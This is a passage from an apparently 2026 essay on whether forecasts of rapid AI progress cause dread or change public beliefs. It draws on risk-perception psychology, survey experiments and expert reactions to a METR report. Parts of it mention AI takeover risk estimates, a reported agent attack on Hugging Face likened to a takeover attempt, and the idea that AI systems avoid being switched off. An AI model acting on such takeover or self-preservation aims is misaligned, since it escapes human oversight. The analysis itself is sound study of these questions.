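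The pattern has exceptions. The 421 survey respondents, who were unusually optimistic about AI progress, expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains some of the gap, but revenue also grew nearly fivefold in a year, when many respondents had expected it to double or triple. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

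Long-range forecasts can also underestimate the pace of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast was based on how much computing power advanced AI would need. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, she came close on spending and the price of computing but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement and 200% to a 243-fold one. Her 30% figure came mainly from one paper about an image-recognition task on which most of the easy gains had already been made.

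Six years later, Cotra was still revising her forecasts upwards. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she revisited her January predictions because AI seemed to have got a paper into a top mathematics journal, which she had predicted wouldn't happen that year. When she looked more closely, she found the result more ambiguous.

### Famous forecasts and complete records

Counting famous failures can't show whether people more often extend trends too far or cut them short, because few people write about a trend that continued roughly as expected and then gradually slowed. People remember von Foerster's doomsday because it was absurd and the solar scenarios because they repeated the same error every year. Alexander's three examples of plateaus predicted too early prove that forecasters make this mistake, but he chose them to make that point.

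The State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor, avoids this problem because it has graded all 69 of the predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The report graded itself, though, and whether a 48% hit rate is impressive depends on how difficult the predictions were. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) goes through the main claims of a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It counts three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Eight claims from one essay are weak evidence about forecasts in general.

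Farmer and Lafond's *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016) comes closer to providing a base rate. They took historical data on 53 technologies and forecast each trend from earlier dates, using only the data available at the time. Their model was a version of Moore's Law in which progress has a steady average rate plus random shocks. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, about as the model predicted. This supports extending a trend as long as the range of outcomes widens with time. But their data mostly concern falling costs, and people tend to keep long records of technologies that went on improving, so a trend in AI test scores may behave differently.

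On the 38 questions with known answers in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. They also failed to beat one that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical forecaster's, but it didn't clearly outperform trend extrapolation.

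The same forecasters who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the real amount was about 10,000. The poor record on AI benchmarks is therefore a reason to distrust low forecasts of AI scores, but not to assume that every technology will advance faster than experts expect.

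The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about long-term dangers. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of existential risk were all close to zero.

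## Why a projected rise in capability produces dread

Forecasting skill doesn't seem to explain who worries most about existential risk. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why some hazards frighten people more than equally deadly ones. Several of their explanations apply to a projected rise in AI capability, although hardly any of the experiments involved AI.

### Dread and the unknown

In a study published in 1978 by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues, members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses rated 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. They judged how risky each one was and scored it on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and whether it kills many people at once. Scores on many of these qualities rose and fell together, and factor analysis, a statistical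 method that looks for such groups, reduced the nine qualities to two factors.

Slovic described the two factors, dread and the unknown, in a 1987 article in Science that covered 81 hazards. Hazards rank high on the unknown factor if they are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Dread was the better predictor of how risky laypeople considered a hazard and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings followed expected annual deaths much more closely than laypeople's did. On a separate list of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th.

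These findings mostly describe averages. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that the factors explain differences between the average ratings of hazards, such as nuclear power and bicycles, but only about a fifth of the variation between individuals' ratings. The factors are therefore better at predicting that people in general will fear AI than at predicting which people will.

### Where AI falls

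AI's place on Slovic's map of perceived risks depends on what people imagine AI doing. A chatbot's bad restaurant recommendation would rank near the bottom on both of the map's factors, dread and unknown risk. An AI takeover would rank near the top on both, because nobody could control it, it would affect everyone, and it would be unprecedented.

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) applied Slovic's approach to 71 short scenarios, among them "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". They surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts, who rated how likely, risky, beneficial and desirable the scenarios were. The experts rated the scenarios as more likely than the public did, but less risky and more beneficial. The two groups agreed fairly well about AI in medical diagnosis and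 crime, and disagreed more about AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions.

Each person rated 15 scenarios, so a typical scenario had about 235 ratings from the public but only 25 from experts. The overall gap is therefore more reliable than the result for any one scenario. The survey had no questions about control or catastrophe, so its results can't be used to place AI on the dread factor.

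A larger survey suggests that most AI researchers don't share the fear of extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from 4,260 researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public.

| View | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
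| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

When asked for their biggest worry, 3% of the researchers named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and hype (5%). These answers don't show that only 3% take extinction seriously, because someone who puts a 10% chance on extinction might still worry more about something likelier. About 5% of the people invited completed the survey, in the summer of 2024, before most of the events that alarmed forecasters in 2026.

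Brauner and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to see technologies they find useful as safe. This would help explain why enthusiastic researchers see less risk, but it can't be the whole explanation. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

### Feelings that hardly respond to probability

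George Loewenstein, Elke Weber, Christopher Hsee and Ned Welch argued in 2001 that people's feelings about a risk can differ from their assessment of it. The assessment takes probability into account, while feelings depend more on how vivid and close the outcome is and respond strongly to the mere possibility of harm.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Hsee published an experiment on this in the same year. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful electric shock. The table gives the median answers.

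| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the loss became 99 times as likely, the amount people would pay to avoid it rose 18-fold, while the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. Most of the effect of the shock's probability came from the change from no chance to a 1% chance.

Someone whose fear of AI works this way would feel nearly as bad about a 1% risk of takeover as about a 50% risk. A capability curve could frighten them just by making takeover seem possible. After that, better evidence about the probability wouldn't change their fear much. However, the participants only imagined the shocks, and extinction is harder to picture than a shock, so the effect could be weaker for AI.

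### A threat that approaches

The clinical psychologist John Riskind used the term "looming vulnerability" for the sense that a threat is growing or closing in faster than one can respond. He and his colleagues found that people who feared spiders were more likely than others to picture a spider moving quickly towards them. This doesn't show whether the fear or the mental image came first, because fear could also make a spider seem to approach.

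Hsee and colleagues (2014) controlled the movement themselves and showed that, for milder feelings, the approach causes the feeling. People felt worse about things that came towards them than about things that stayed still or moved away, even when the things weren't unpleasant to begin with. This held for movement in space, for events drawing nearer in time and for outcomes becoming more probable.

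A predicted AI event gets closer gradually as time passes, but it can also get closer suddenly when the forecast is revised. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Eli Lifland's median estimate for when an AI could take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027 when he read METR's November report. Such a sudden shift may be why a revised forecast can frighten someone who had lived calmly with the old one.

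Exponential growth could add to the effect, since on a linear axis the curve gets steeper over time. But Hsee and colleagues compared approaching things with still or receding ones, so their result doesn't show that an accelerating approach feels worse than a steady one.

### Waiting, control and distance

Waiting for something bad can be unpleasant in itself. Gregory Berns and colleagues (2006) gave 32 volunteers electric shocks to the foot while scanning their brains, and let them choose between shocks of different strengths after different delays, up to 27 seconds. Nine disliked waiting so much that they chose a stronger shock just to have it sooner.

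Unlike an AI catastrophe, the shocks in this experiment were certain, and participants knew when they would come. The experiment also suggests that a short timeline could increase dread by bringing the threat nearer, but reduce it by leaving less time to dread.

Control is more clearly relevant to AI. James Geer, Gerald Davison and Robert Gatchel (1970) told one group of volunteers that they could shorten electric shocks by reacting quickly, and told another group only that the shocks would become shorter. Both groups then received the same shocks. The first group showed fewer signs of stress in skin measurements, although their reactions made no difference to the shocks. Most people who see METR's chart have no influence over AI companies and don't believe they have any.

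How close a danger seems also affects how threatening it feels. Sucharita Chandran and Geeta Menon (2004) described health risks as striking a large number of people either every day or every year. The daily version made the danger seem closer and more concrete, and people thought they were more at risk themselves. Moving a forecast from 2060 to next year brings the danger closer in time in much the same way. It may still seem distant in other respects, for example if readers think it will happen to technology companies in California.

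### The same deaths on two axes

The closest test of whether a chart's design changes fear comes from the pandemic. Alessandro Romano, Chiara Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed Americans the number of COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. Of those who saw the linear axis, 84% answered a basic question about the graph correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. The choice of axis also changed how worried people were and which policies they preferred, even though they had been seeing such figures in the news every day.

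Semra Sevi and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Canada in 2020 and found that the choice of axis did not affect support for confinement. The experiments asked about different policies in different countries, so both results could be right. The finding about comprehension is better supported, because the Lithuanian students who read Spanish case numbers made the same kind of mistake on a logarithmic axis.

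No published experiment seems to have varied how AI progress is plotted and then measured fear. The claim that AI charts cause dread is therefore inferred from studies of spiders, shocks and COVID. COVID charts counted deaths, whereas METR's chart shows hours of software work, so viewers have to imagine the harm themselves. An experimenter could test the link by showing people METR's data on a linear axis, on a logarithmic axis or as a list of tasks, and asking separately what they expect and how afraid they are.

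### The reactions of November 2026

The day after METR published its report on Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra called it "the most important update we have gotten about AI risk" in a couple of years (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report. Mother Jones quotes her as expecting that AI systems produced by such a feedback loop could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict".

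On 10 November the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. Announcing the change, he said, "I am scared, sad, and angry" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz).

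Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three lectures that month in a private capacity. He began the first by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", which he called his most important sentence (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). In an interview, he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

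Of these three, only Kokotajlo names a feeling in these statements. Cotra judges the importance of some evidence, and Christiano estimates a probability. They give a forecast and an estimate of harm, though both may well feel dread, and it is natural to infer it from a 10% chance of losing control of the world.

Christiano's estimate of takeover risk depends heavily on how likely superintelligence is to lead to a takeover, not only on how soon it arrives. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover within that time requires superintelligence, his 10% risk of takeover implies that superintelligence would lead to one about 30% of the time. The 30% is rough because his 10% allows for some precautions. Someone who accepted his forecast but thought a takeover would follow only 3% of the time would put the risk at 1%, the figure he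 rejects.

According to Mother Jones, even most people who fear extreme risks from AI think those risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. When Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity "might no longer be in control of our future within 3-12 months", his readers didn't agree on what he was warning about. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

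### Curves, incidents, colleagues and inside knowledge

The timing of the forecasts helps separate the effect of the curve from the effect of the attack on Hugging Face. Kokotajlo's August forecast came about a month after the attack, but his dates moved sharply only after METR's report. Lifland and colleagues call the report the biggest single influence on their new forecasts. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's figures imply. Cotra considered the report much bigger news than the attack.

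Incidents can change what people expect a powerful AI to do without changing when they expect it. Christiano draws on evidence about both. According to the summary that accompanies his lectures, the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. Someone who fears AI because of how it might behave wouldn't be reassured by slower progress, though it would give them more time.

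Fear also passes between colleagues. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, warned that humanity was in "very deep trouble" unless it stopped almost immediately, and quoted Cotra's judgement in support. Cotra had thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post. She is married to Christiano, which Mother Jones mentions to illustrate how small this community is. These connections don't make their arguments wrong, but they mean that the warnings are not independent.

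Suppose the odds of a disaster are 1 to 10, or about 9%, and an expert is twice as likely to sound alarmed if the disaster is coming as if it isn't. Three independent alarms would multiply the odds by eight and raise the probability to 44%. If all three experts are reacting to the same report in the same way, their alarms count as one, and the probability rises only to 17%.

Anthropic's redactions make inside knowledge harder to assess. In his first post on the report, thezvi says that people with access to such information had been raising the alarm for some time, and asks why anyone was surprised. Yet he also notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so people who know the field well needed the internal data to change their minds. Cotra and the AI Futures Project worked from the public version, so their alarm rests partly on trust in METR, which may be reasonable,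 rather than on having seen the evidence themselves.

### Why the same curve leaves most people calm

The line on a capability chart isn't frightening by itself. In Cotra's post, the alarming part comes from several further steps:

1. AI capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and capability improves twice as fast, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast.
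2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so the effective amount of work must have risen by a factor of 2² to 3², or four to nine.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes more work still, perhaps ten times the old amount.

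She then asks readers to imagine every researcher at Anthropic living through ten days for each day that passes outside. That image is far more disturbing than a line that becomes twice as steep, but readers must follow the economics and accept its assumptions to reach it.

Even people who explain AI for a living can find a figure like "twice as fast" hard to grasp. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that she does, though she had just read what may be "the scariest AI report I've ever seen". She makes it concrete with a comparison that viewers who see only the chart don't get, between a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo in late 2023 and a system that, by Anthropic's account, could work alone for more than 30 hours in late 2025.

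Others understand the forecast and don't find it frightening. When Lifland gave his range of 3 to 12 months, a poster called janus replied, "3 months would be wild. I'm here for it." An investor could expect profits from the same trend, and a patient might hope for new drugs. The motivated reasoning that Meikle and Bonner studied may also keep some people from accepting a conclusion they dislike.

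Disagreement about the future also explains part of the calm. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20% and doesn't expect full automation until 2040, while Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion by then above 50%. Both agree that the situation is serious enough to need a workable plan, so someone who gives a lower probability isn't necessarily indifferent.

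Ignorance explains this dread less well than it seems to. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier, and others in which familiarity was associated with greater trust. Teaching people about AI could therefore increase or reduce their fear.

### When dread fits and when it misleads

Slovic argued that laypeople's risk ratings reflect more than mistakes about death rates. A hazard that kills 1,000 people every year and one that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million both kill 1,000 people a year on average. It is reasonable to fear the second more, because a society can recover from steady losses more easily than from a sudden catastrophe. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to recover. Dread of a hazard that is catastrophic, involuntary and hard to control can therefore be sensible.

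For fear to be fitting, the danger also has to be likely enough. If Christiano is right that the risk of takeover is around 10% over the next year, strong fear is fitting. But he says that no quantitative model supports such numbers and that any figure is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion", so the fear can't be better founded than that opinion.

Dread misleads people when they treat it as evidence of danger. In 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky showed that the bad mood caused by reading a newspaper account of one person's tragic death raised readers' estimates of how often people die from many other causes, including unrelated ones. Similarly, someone who has spent a week reading about rogue AI agents may come to think extinction is more likely without having learned anything about its probability.

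Different emotions can push estimates in different directions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues asked a national sample of Americans to dwell on either their fear or their anger about terrorism. Those who dwelt on fear gave higher estimates of future risks than those who dwelt on anger. The study doesn't show which way a mix of fear, sadness and anger would bias a forecast.

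Dread can also lead people into greater danger. Many Americans drove instead of flying in the year after the September 11 attacks, and Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads as a result. To avoid a kind of death that ranks high on the dread factor, they took a greater risk of one that doesn't.

Explicit calculations offer some protection against the influence of a forecaster's mood. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and most of the answers fell between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Readers can check these methods, though several rely on data from Anthropic. The team says it published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that the modelling may contain errors. Alarm that makes researchers hurry can harm a forecast even when it doesn't bias their judgement.

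Zvi Mowshowitz warns against planning as though superintelligence can't arrive as early as 2027, and against planning as though everything will happen in 2027, with no fallback if it doesn't.

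## Whether forecasts of rapid AI progress change what people believe

The forecasters who changed their predicted dates because of METR's report on Anthropic had studied it and knew the debate behind it. Most people see such forecasts in a headline or a paragraph of an article. Researchers have tested the effect of such short messages by showing them to randomly chosen people and comparing their answers with a control group's. Warnings often increase concern a little, but predicting an earlier date doesn't seem to increase it further.

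### The same warning with three dates

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults about "transformative AI". Participants read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to be able to replace software engineers, legal clerks, teachers, nurses and many other workers. One group read that this would happen in 2026, another in 2030 and a third in 2060, while a control group read no date. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

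UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that forecasts with nearer dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, and did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a date were more worried about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the forecasts barely changed people's views on when job losses would come, the belief they should have affected most directly. That piece also reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but the journal article's abstract reports no such general effect.

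The experiment was large enough to detect a moderate effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a difference between two of them would be statistically significant if it exceeded about 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.29, the average that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals, but it would probably have missed an effect of 0.05.

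Before chatbots became popular, Zhang found in three experiments that making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it (*No rage against machines*, Berkman Klein Center, 2019).

### Why 2060 might worry people more than 2026

Only the people who read the 2060 date were significantly more worried about job loss than the control group. Menon and Zhang suggest this forecast may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption.

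The later date's greater credibility can explain the result only if it raises average worry by more than the greater distance lowers it. Suppose that accepting the 2026 date increases a person's worry three times as much as accepting the 2060 date, and that people who reject a date don't become more or less worried. The 2060 date will then raise average worry more only if more than three times as many people believe it.

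A Swedish survey from later in 2024 suggests that this is possible. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked whether AI would lead to machines that could do every type of job as well as humans. Fewer than 5% of respondents expected this within five years, while 28% expected it at some point. The other 72% said it would never happen, so most of them would presumably have rejected 2060 as well.

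American polls make disbelief look less likely. In 2023 the median American expected AI to have "general intelligence" in two years, according to *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of surveys by the nonprofit Sentience Institute. To someone who expected that, 2026 would have seemed late. But the median for "human-level AI" was five years, so respondents apparently thought general intelligence required less than human ability. Someone can therefore expect AI to have general intelligence soon and still doubt that it will replace nurses.

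Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts, so their explanation remains a guess. The pattern could also be chance. If all three dates truly raised worry by just the amount needed for significance, exactly one of the three groups would show a significant increase about a quarter of the time. The 2060 group's result therefore doesn't establish that the 2060 date is more worrying than the 2026 date. Establishing that would require comparing the two groups directly.

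Even if disbelief was the reason in 2024, it may not be now. The best models could then complete software tasks that take people a few minutes, and far more people have since used AI or read about what it can do. In a comparison of economic forecasts from March 2026, the median member of the American public and the median economist both expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but only small declines in the share of people working or looking for work. People can therefore believe in rapid progress without expecting mass unemployment. But people who remember hearing that AI would replace them by 2026 may be less willing to believe the next date. Repeating the experiment with 2028 instead of 2026, and asking participants whether they believed the date, would show which effect is stronger.

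### Headlines about catastrophe

Critics such as Lennard say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's benefits or about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts differed in content but not in tone.

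The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
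| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, about three or four would appear to be supported by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The only sign of distraction is the lower rating for the impact of present harms in the second experiment. That difference narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger.

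The headlines changed beliefs about catastrophe only slightly. The change was a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, or about 6% of its range, and about 3% of the range on the ten-point scale. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, which combines likelihood with capability. Someone can believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without thinking that it probably will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem and asked about capability, likelihood and impact separately in the third experiment, but they emphasize the increase in perceived capability.

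These experiments measured readers' concern, not media or political attention. A person can rate two dangers as serious at once, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Coverage of extinction could still crowd out coverage of biased algorithms without making any reader less worried about them. The results do weaken the claim that readers themselves worry less about one danger when they worry more about the other.

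Participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe regardless of which headlines they read. This supports Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to begin with harms people already recognise, but it gives campaigners little reason to avoid mentioning extinction. Gilardi, quoted in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, says the debate "shouldn’t be 'either-or.'"

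### Experts who objected to the graph

People who work on AI might respond differently, since they can judge the arguments for themselves. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academic researchers. They rated nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after a short reading. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The survey randomly assigned each expert one of four texts:

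- a summary of the problem of controlling AI by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook
- Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the essay that extrapolated to human-level AI by 2027
- a WIRED article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction, as a baseline.

Concern rose slightly after the readings, but neither the rise nor the differences between texts were statistically significant. Field suggests that the experts hold coherent worldviews and may defend them. But only 87 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. The survey rules out a dramatic change in concern, but with groups that small, a shift of a quarter of a point, like the one headlines produced among members of the public in Hoes and Gilardi's study, would probably have gone undetected.

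Some experts commented directly on extrapolation. One complained that the reading's claims about steady improvement resembled Ray Kurzweil's arguments from Moore's Law, in which matching the brain's number of neurons is enough for human-level intelligence. Another wrote, "They extrapolate naively from a graph/set of datapoints", and pointed out that extending Moore's Law far enough gives transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom. The same expert claimed that trends can't predict the future at all, but Farmer and Lafond's test on past technologies showed that they can.

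Another essay with the same extrapolation is unlikely to persuade people with these objections, but new measurements might. METR's report changed Eli Lifland's forecast even though he already knew the arguments well. However, he was much more inclined to trust such evidence than a typical academic in Field's survey.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety research. Of all the experts, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Field thinks unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism. But familiarity with this idea accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether experts thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and people who are already worried may be more likely to read about AI safety.

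### Information that did change people's views

American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, were easier to persuade in an experiment that began in February 2023. They were hired to rate how positive or negative eight expert comments were. Each worker was randomly assigned comments about either AI or fashion that were either mostly positive or mostly negative. Several days later, a seemingly unrelated employer asked them whether governments should use algorithms instead of people to make various decisions. About 1,500 completed this last survey.

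The comments still changed workers' views on using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Support was 12 percentage points higher among those who had read about AI's benefits than among those who had read nothing about AI, and 8 points lower among those who had read about its risks. Sceptics became more favourable after reading positive comments, and supporters became less favourable after reading negative ones. The comments had little effect on views about parole decisions, which most people firmly wanted a human to make.

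Several things could explain why these workers changed their minds when Field's experts and Menon and Zhang's participants mostly didn't. The workers had to judge each comment, choose the most persuasive one and explain their choice, which takes more thought than reading a paragraph. The comments also included reasons, such as accuracy or racial bias, while a date isn't a reason to support retraining. Most people had no settled opinion about algorithms and building inspections, and only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, which had come out less than three months earlier. The experts had spent years forming their views. The experiments differ in all these ways, so it's unclear from them which difference matters most.

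A message that includes a policy may also change people's views more than a forecast alone. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 experiment in which some of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy saw statements by a fictitious politician. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. It raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% in the control group. A balanced version raised it by 4 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

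This seems to contradict Menon and Zhang's results on policy, but the two experiments agree more on specific questions. All three of the politician's statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. The pessimistic statement didn't clearly raise it more than the others, but it increased support for taxing robots compared with the optimistic one. It also made people 12 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their views, though some may just have been repeating what they had read.

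Battiston and colleagues describe a study in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of AI doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. Seeing AI do their work may convince people more than reading a forecast that it will do so in 2026.

Information can also calm people. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) found that most people in its American and German surveys saw digital technology as a major threat to employment. Reading scientific findings about its likely effects on jobs reduced their concern, though the response depended on what they already believed. This is one reason to doubt that the public is simply too complacent, since people may underestimate how fast AI is improving and still expect more job losses than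 the research at the time supported.

### Public timelines and concern

Polls over several years show larger changes. Americans were significantly more concerned about AI in 2023 than in 2021, according to *Public opinion on AI safety*, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that expected timelines were also getting shorter. Timelines can shorten even if the expected date stays the same, since someone who always expects AI in 2030 would answer nine years in 2021 and seven in 2023.

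ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so people had new experiences with AI as well as new forecasts. The surveys can't separate the effects of experience and forecasts, or show how much of the change came from news about jobs, schools or deepfakes.

The Swedish survey polled 1,026 respondents once, in the summer and autumn of 2024, so it can't show a trend. It does show that many people's expectations differ from what they would get by extrapolating AI progress. More respondents expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34%) than expected AI to do every job as well as humans (28%), although extrapolation would usually put AI matching humans at every job first. People who rated their knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later, so better-informed people don't necessarily have shorter timelines.

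The wording of a question can affect people's answers as much as what they know. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. When the same survey asked about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. A change of a few years between two polls means little unless both asked the same question.

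### One message and months of news

A survey experiment measures the effect of one extra message on people who have already heard many. Menon and Zhang's control group had lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT. If that news had made everyone more worried, the experiment could not have detected the change, because it would have affected the control group as much as the other groups.

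Small effects can also accumulate. Suppose each week's news moves beliefs by 0.05 standard deviations and people keep 80% of the total shift from one week to the next. The shift then grows towards

0.05 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.25

standard deviations, and gets most of the way there within three months. An experiment the size of Menon and Zhang's would probably miss the effect of a single week but would easily detect the total. If people kept only half of the shift each week, the total would level off at 0.10, and the experiment might miss that too.

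Following the news for months also differs from reading one paragraph because people hear about a forecast from several sources, discuss it with friends and see events that seem to confirm it, such as the attack on Hugging Face. In the pandemic experiments, correcting people's growth estimates increased support for distancing, but the participants were also surrounded by evidence that the danger was real.

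Survey experiments can also exaggerate the effect of a message. Participants are paid to read it, while people at home can skip the article. Most of these experiments also asked their questions in the same session, although the Mechanical Turk study checked several days later.

Asking the same questions repeatedly would better show how beliefs change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in which about 1,300 American adults answered core questions about AI in February and March 2026, and a similar number answered the same questions in June and July. Both rounds came before Coxon's post and METR's report on Anthropic, so they provide a baseline for measuring changes in belief after the autumn's warnings. To find out what caused a later change, researchers would have to send regular AI news to a random half of a panel for several months and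 question both halves throughout. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys its expert panel every month, but it doesn't vary what the experts read.

Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned a Cornell University trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, with the usual one-session design. They intended to show 1,500 people a video on how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated topic in economics. They scheduled the trial for June 2026, but four months later the trial registry still showed no results. Another registered trial, *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, compares six kinds of information, including warnings about disrupted jobs, explanations of the opportunities AI creates, and practical instruction in using AI. It may help show whether the warnings work better than the instruction.

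## Whether forecasts of rapid AI progress change what people do

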